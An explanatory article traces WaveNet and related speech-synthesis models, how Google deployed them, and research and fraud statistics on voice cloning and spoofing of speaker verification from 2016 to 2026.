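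The 2016 WaveNet had scored 4.21. *Parallel WaveNet* attributes the improvement to better audio. The new teacher produced 24,000 samples a second instead of 16,000 and stored each in 16 bits instead of 8. DeepMind also lengthened the filters from 2 to 3 so that the receptive field would still cover enough time at the higher rate. The teacher had all of these changes before distillation began, so distillation made the model faster but did not improve its quality.

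Better audio may not explain the whole gain either. The training data had grown from about 25 hours to 65, and the scores come from different listening tests. The concatenative system's score rose more than WaveNet's between the two tests, from 3.86 to 4.19, so WaveNet's lead fell from 0.35 to 0.22.

### Google Assistant and Cloud Text-to-Speech

On 4 October 2017, van den Oord and Walters announced that WaveNet was generating the Assistant's US English and Japanese voices on all platforms. It ran on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. They published these scores:

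| Voice | Hours of recordings | Best system without WaveNet | WaveNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English I | 65 | 4.186 | 4.347 | 0.161 |
| US English II | 21 | 4.089 | 4.314 | 0.225 |
| US English, third party | 9 | 3.418 | 3.966 | 0.548 |
| Japanese | 28 | 4.072 | 4.236 | 0.164 |

Human speech scored 4.667, so the first voice closed about a third of the gap between the older system and a person. The voice with the least data gained the most. Van den Oord and Walters explained that a single network can learn from several speakers at once and then produce a good voice for someone with few recordings. In an even stronger example from the later paper, the distilled voice of a male English speaker with 10 hours of recordings scored 4.47, compared with 3.77 for the parametric system and 3.65 for the concatenative one.

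Google began selling the technology to other companies on 27 March 2018, when Cloud Text-to-Speech opened as a public trial with 32 voices in 12 languages and regional variants. Only some of the voices, all in US English, used WaveNet. Aharon (2018), in *Introducing Cloud Text-to-Speech powered by DeepMind WaveNet technology*, reported an average MOS of 4.1 for these, over 20% better than the standard voices, and wrote that they reduced the gap with human speech by over 70%. The figures imply that the standard voices scored only about 3.4, much lower than the Assistant's old voices, so they don't show that WaveNet had improved since October.

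Aharon's post describes WaveNet as generating audio one sample at a time, but the speed it gives, 50 milliseconds to generate one second of speech, is the parallel version's. "WaveNet" had become a product name that also covered the parallel version, which lacked the original's defining feature of generating samples one at a time.

The service left its trial phase on 28 August 2018. By then it had 56 voices, 26 of which used WaveNet, as Aharon reported in *Announcing updates to Cloud Speech-to-Text* (2018). The WaveNet voices now included Dutch, German, Italian and Japanese.

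### WaveRNN: sample by sample on a phone

Parallel WaveNet got its speed by giving up sample-by-sample generation. In February 2018, Kalchbrenner and colleagues showed that a model could also gain speed by still generating samples in order but doing far less work for each one. Their WaveRNN is a single-layer recurrent network that performs 5 large multiplications per sample, compared with WaveNet's 60.

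WaveRNN also splits each 16-bit audio sample into a coarse half and a fine half. It picks one of 256 values for the coarse half and then, given that choice, one of 256 for the fine half, instead of making a single choice among 65,536 values.

In a paired test with 800 ratings, listeners had no significant preference between WaveRNN and WaveNet, although WaveRNN's MOS was somewhat lower (4.37 against 4.51). To fit the network on a phone, the researchers removed about 95% of its weights during training. Large networks with most of their weights removed sounded better than small, complete networks with the same number of weights. The phone version scored 4.33, but listeners in a paired test noticed that it was worse than the full WaveRNN.

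| Network | Chip | Samples a second | Time for one second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, with caching | P100 GPU | 172 | 140 s |
| WaveNet, custom program | P100 GPU | 8,000 | 3 s |
| WaveRNN, custom program | P100 GPU | 96,000 | 0.25 s |
| Parallel WaveNet | P100 GPU | over 500,000 | under 0.05 s |
| WaveRNN, phone version | Snapdragon 835 | 29,100 to 31,400 | about 0.8 s |
| WaveRNN, phone version | Snapdragon 808 | 19,800 to 21,600 | 1.1 to 1.2 s |

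The researchers estimated the phone speeds by timing the individual operations. They estimated that the model would run well above real time on the Snapdragon 835 and slightly below it on the older 808.

Google later used WaveRNN in its video-calling app Duo. When part of a call fails to arrive, a system called WaveNetEQ generates the missing speech. Google Research's *Improving Audio Quality in Duo with WaveNetEQ* explains that this has to happen on the phone because end-to-end encryption prevents a server from processing the sound.

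### What replaced these methods

Distillation was awkward because it required training two networks in turn and balancing several losses. Gritsenko, Salimans and colleagues review the alternatives that followed in *A Spectral Energy Distance for Parallel Speech Synthesis* (2020). WaveGlow and FloWaveNet are flows that can learn from recordings without a teacher, but they need around 100 convolutional layers and train slowly. MelGAN, GAN-TTS and Parallel WaveGAN are GANs, which train two networks against each other. They generate speech in parallel with smaller networks, but the competition can make training unstable. Gritsenko and colleagues judged the GANs' speech quality to be still below WaveNet's.

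Their own method compares the spectrograms of generated and real speech, and it had a version of the silence problem. If training only rewards similarity to the recording, the network produces an average that resembles no real speech. They therefore generated two versions of every clip and rewarded the network for making them different, which serves the same purpose as the entropy term in Parallel WaveNet. Without this reward, the MOS fell from 4.03 to 3.00 and the speech sounded metallic.

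Google's newest voices come from large language models, which normally generate output one token at a time. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* counts 25 audio tokens per second of sound from Gemini-TTS, so each token covers 40 milliseconds, much longer than a single audio sample. If the model generates these tokens in order, a second of speech takes 25 steps, compared with 24,000 for a WaveNet at the Assistant's sample rate.

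### WaveNet voices today

Google still sells WaveNet voices in late 2026, but lists them under "Legacy TTS models" in its pricing. They cost $4 per million characters after a free monthly allowance, the same as the standard voices. Chirp 3: HD, one of the newer types, costs $30. In its voice documentation, Google Cloud lists WaveNet as generally available and suitable for general purposes, and recommends Chirp 3: HD for conversational agents. Its main product page, *Text-to-Speech AI*, promotes Gemini-TTS and Chirp 3 and mentions WaveNet only under pricing.

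The older voices have also become harder to find. When a customer complained that most of them had vanished from Google's web console, a reply in the forum thread *Major Bug for Text-to-Speech Still Not Fixed* explained that the product team had chosen to show only Chirp 3 HD there. Developers could still use the others through the programming interface. The surviving WaveNet voices are not necessarily the same as in 2018. Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes* list quality improvements to twelve of them in October 2022 alone, and Google has since replaced several others with new voices of similar quality and accent.

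## Early worries about impersonation and what followed

A synthetic voice can sound human without passing for anyone the listener knows, as Google Assistant's voices do. Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular person, but it doesn't necessarily fool anyone. IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* reported that in March 2018 the company CereProc used fragments of John F. Kennedy's recorded voice to create the speech he had planned to give in Dallas on the day he was assassinated. Because Kennedy never gave that speech, hardly anyone could mistake it for a genuine recording. Deception also requires a listener who believes the real person is speaking, and a good human mimic can achieve that without a computer.

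The worry that followed WaveNet and its rivals was that computers would make such deception easy. It rests on four premises:

- Synthetic speech sounds human.
- A program can copy a person's voice from a short recording.
- Copying is quick and cheap.
- Neither listeners nor software notice the fake.

### Could the 2016 WaveNet impersonate anyone?

The listening tests had shown that WaveNet came close to sounding human, but the evidence that it could copy people was much weaker. Van den Oord and colleagues wrote in their blog post that its speech "mimics any human voice". In their paper, however, it reproduced only 109 speakers, all of them in its training data, with an average of 24 minutes each. Copying anyone new would have required adding an entry to its list of speakers and training it further.

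That network also produced speech-like sounds instead of real words. The WaveNets that could read sentences aloud each had a single voice, learned from over 24 hours of recordings. No network in the paper let a user choose both the speaker and the sentence.

Generating speech was also slow. As for detection, van den Oord and colleagues asked listeners how natural the speech sounded, but not whether it came from a person or a machine. They also did not test it on speaker verification software, which checks a speaker's claimed identity by voice. In 2016, then, WaveNet more or less satisfied one of the four premises.

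### VoCo and Lyrebird

Two other systems prompted much of the early alarm. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated an audio editor called VoCo. According to a BBC report, republished by Amwal Al Ghad as *Adobe Voco ‘Photoshop-for-voice’ arouses controversy*, the presenter played a recording of a man saying he had kissed his dogs and his wife, then typed changes into the transcript. Seconds later, the recording had the man saying he had kissed "Jordan three times". VoCo needed about 20 minutes of the person's speech to do this.

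VoCo worked quite differently from WaveNet. Emery (2017) explains in *Technology edits voices like text* that it searched the existing recording for fragments that would join smoothly into the new word, much as concatenative synthesis does. It used a robotic synthetic version of the sentence as a guide to how the word should sound in context. In a listening test, people took the edited recordings for genuine more than 60% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because VoCo was built to add or replace words, and the rest of the recording was real.

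Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling, told the BBC that software such as Adobe's VoCo would make it hard for lawyers and journalists to use recordings as evidence. Some banks had also begun to identify telephone customers by voice. The companies selling these checks said that VoCo would not fool them, because their software analyses different features of a voice than people notice. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, said that only testing could settle the matter.

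Adobe replied that it was looking into watermarks, hidden marks in the audio that would reveal the use of its software. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) asked whether courts would then discount a genuine recording because it had no watermark. That objection applies if the watermark marks authentic recordings, but if it marks fakes, as Adobe seems to have meant, its absence proves nothing, because a forger can use other software. IEEE Spectrum made much the same point in 2018, noting that nothing guaranteed that everyone would follow the same rules. Forensic detection was no more dependable at the time, and Mikel Rodriguez, a researcher at the Mitre Corporation, told the magazine that no tool worked in every case.

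Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced its system in April 2017. The system first learned from many speakers and could then copy a new voice from a one-minute sample. Co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson explained in Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* that this works because different voices have a lot in common. He also said that Lyrebird could generate thousands of sentences in a second.

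But it didn't sound very human. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that it buzzed, sounded slightly robotic and lacked the breathing and lip sounds that WaveNet reproduced. He expected convincing real-time copies to take a few more years.

In *Forging Voice* (2017), the security technologist Bruce Schneier was more worried about those live copies than about doctored recordings. He asked readers to imagine an attacker on the telephone who sounds like someone the victim knows. This ranking seems right to me, since people can have an expert examine a recording before they act on it, which they usually can't do during a phone call.

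Lyrebird responded by trying to raise public awareness. It warned on its website that people could use the software to tamper with evidence or assume someone else's identity, and said it hoped everyone would soon know that such copying was possible. Adam Finkelstein, one of VoCo's creators at Princeton, pointed out that people had already become more sceptical of photographs after Photoshop. Baumann thought experts would probably still be able to find signs of tampering, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check."

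### Copying a voice from ten seconds of speech

In 2018, DeepMind and Google removed WaveNet's need for hours of recordings of each new voice. In *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech*, Chen, Assael and colleagues (2018) trained a WaveNet on about 500 hours of audiobook speech from 2,302 people and another 300 hours from 10 American speakers. During training, the network learned 200 numbers for each speaker, which replaced the speaker's single position in a list. Similar voices can have similar numbers, and a new voice needs only a new set of numbers rather than a new input.

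The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and searches for the numbers that make the new speaker's recordings most probable:

ê = argmaxₑ Σ ln p(x | l, f; e, w).

Here x is a recording, l its linguistic features, f its pitch, e the speaker's 200 numbers and w the network's weights. The sum runs over all the new speaker's recordings. A better method starts from the result and also adjusts the weights. With so many weights and so little audio, the network could easily memorise the recordings, so the researchers kept back a tenth of them and stopped training when predictions on that tenth no longer improved. In a third method, a separate network estimates the 200 numbers directly from the audio, with no further training.

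Listeners then rated how similar the copies were to real recordings of the same people, from 1 (not at all similar) to 5 (extremely similar). One set of speakers came from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, and the other from VCTK, which supplied the 109 voices used in 2016. The new network had not been trained on any VCTK speech.

| What the researchers fitted to the new speaker | Audio from the speaker | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
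|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's numbers and network | 10 seconds | 3.41 | 3.51 |
| Speaker's numbers and network | Up to 5 min (LibriSpeech) or 10 min (VCTK) | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Speaker's numbers only | 10 seconds | 3.42 | 3.07 |
| Speaker's numbers only | Up to 5 or 10 min | 3.56 | 3.18 |
| Nothing (separate network estimates the numbers) | 10 seconds | 2.47 | 2.07 |
| Real recordings, for comparison | – | 4.30 | 4.59 |

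Listeners rated voice copies made from ten seconds of speech between "moderately" and "very" similar to the original, and copies made from a few minutes close to "very" similar. Copies made from up to five minutes of LibriSpeech audio scored 4.13 for naturalness, compared with 4.38 for real speech. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that listeners could still hear a difference between the copies and the real person.

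Speaker verification software had more trouble with the copies. The program in this experiment reduces each recording to a list of numbers and accepts it if the list is close enough to the claimed speaker's average. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts strangers. On LibriSpeech, this was 2.47% for real speech and 1.85% for the best copies, so the program matched copies to the right person slightly more reliably than real recordings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the copies vary less than real speech and stay closer to a speaker's average. On VCTK, the rates were 2.79% for real speech and 4.33% for the best copies.

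The researchers also had the program try to separate real recordings from synthetic copies of the same person's voice. On the VCTK speech dataset, it scored a real recording above a copy only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the program was designed to tell people apart, not to detect synthetic speech.

Chen and colleagues end their paper by warning that needing less data makes both beneficial and harmful uses more likely. They considered their method's need for clean, high-quality recordings a barrier to misuse, and called for more research on preventing and detecting misuse. The network had essentially the 2016 design, so its slowness was another barrier.

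### People, speaker verification and detectors in 2019

A large public test soon addressed Murdoch's question about voice checks. *ASV spoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of fake speech that universities and companies produced for a contest in detecting it. The makers of each system had 200 recorded sentences from every target speaker, so the test does not measure how well a voice can be copied from a few seconds of audio. The fakes were fed directly into the software without passing through a microphone or a room, which is the best case for an attacker.

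In this test, the speaker verification software had to accept the real person and reject the fakes, so a high equal error rate means the fakes fooled it. A rate above 50% means the software rated the fakes as more like the target than the target's own recordings. The last column gives the equal error rates of two basic detectors, which only had to tell real speech from fake.

| How the system made the sound | Speaker verification error | Errors of the two detectors |
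|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, from text (A12) | 46.2% | 4.7% and 4.9% |
| WaveNet, converting another synthetic voice (A15) | 58.9% | 1.3% and 2.2% |
| Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN (A10) | 57.7% | 15.2% and 19.0% |
| Tacotron 2 with Griffin-Lim (A11) | 59.6% | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| Joined fragments of recordings (A16) | 64.5% | 0.0% and 6.3% |
| Real speech from other people | 2.5% | – |

Speaker verification on its own failed badly, and the older technology of joining speech fragments fooled it even more often than WaveNet did. The detectors did far better and caught most of the WaveNet speech, though their training examples included speech from another WaveNet system.

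The two versions of Tacotron 2 differ only in the last step, which turns a spectrogram into a waveform. Both fooled speaker verification systems equally well, but the version that used WaveRNN was much harder to detect as fake. A realistic waveform apparently matters less for imitating a particular person than for hiding that the speech is synthetic.

Wang and colleagues also asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to judge whether each voice came from a human or a machine, and whether it belonged to the customer in an earlier recording. Listeners could hardly distinguish the WaveRNN system from the real speakers, and their judgements of identity showed no significant difference between the two. They detected the Griffin-Lim version much more easily. The researchers found a similar contrast between a WaveNet system and an otherwise identical one with an older vocoder.

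People and software made different mistakes. Listeners easily recognised speech from one system (A13) as fake, though it gave both the speaker verification software and the detectors a lot of trouble. That is a reason to use both human listeners and software, but the combination doesn't help against a system like the WaveRNN one, which did well against listeners and software alike.

### Google Duplex and Tim Shaw's voice

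In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that makes telephone calls on a user's behalf. Duplex used WaveNet and Tacotron alongside concatenative synthesis. In the recordings Google played, it booked a haircut and called a restaurant, occasionally saying "um", and the people who answered gave no sign of realising that they were talking to a computer. Duplex did not pose as any particular person, but critics objected that it let people believe they were speaking to a human. Within days, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Such disclosure is a good rule for a company that wants to keep its customers' trust, but fraudsters will ignore it.

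Voice cloning could also help people who had lost their speech. Tim Shaw, a former American football player, could no longer speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles. People with ALS can record phrases in advance, but they can play back only those phrases. *Using WaveNet technology to reunite speech-impaired users with their original voices* (Chen, Casagrande and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind and Google spent six months recreating Shaw's voice from about 30 minutes of old recordings. When the synthetic voice read out a letter he had written to his younger self, Shaw said he didn't remember the voice, but his father did.

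Despite the title of that post, the final voice came from WaveRNN and Tacotron, not WaveNet. The team had begun with the adaptation method from 2018 but switched, partly because WaveRNN runs faster and needs no distillation. The result still lacked the expressiveness of a real voice. According to Google's *How Tim Shaw regained his voice*, a high-quality voice required 30 to 40 minutes of recordings or more, far more than the ten-second experiments used. Shaw had enough material because he had given many interviews as a player, and the same abundance of recordings makes public figures easy targets for impersonation.

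### Cloned voices and fraud in 2025 and 2026

Listeners now struggle to detect commercial voice clones. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about 80% of comparisons. They recognised only about 60% of the AI-generated voices as fake. Results vary a lot with the speech and the listeners, and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts accuracy in many studies between 60% and 80%. Knowing the speaker may not help much. In one experiment that the 2026 paper reviews, participants detected a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases, a situation similar to the phone call Schneier had described.

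Training people to listen for flaws in synthetic speech has sometimes improved their accuracy. However, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime. These scams use fake profiles, documents and videos as well as voices. Calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*, or roughly 0.6% of the AI total. The figures do not show whether any of the losses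 involved WaveNet.

The true losses may be considerably higher, because victims who don't suspect a clone won't report one. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI considered its AI figures a possible underestimate. Fraud against businesses that involved AI-written emails or cloned voices caused more than $30 million in additional losses.
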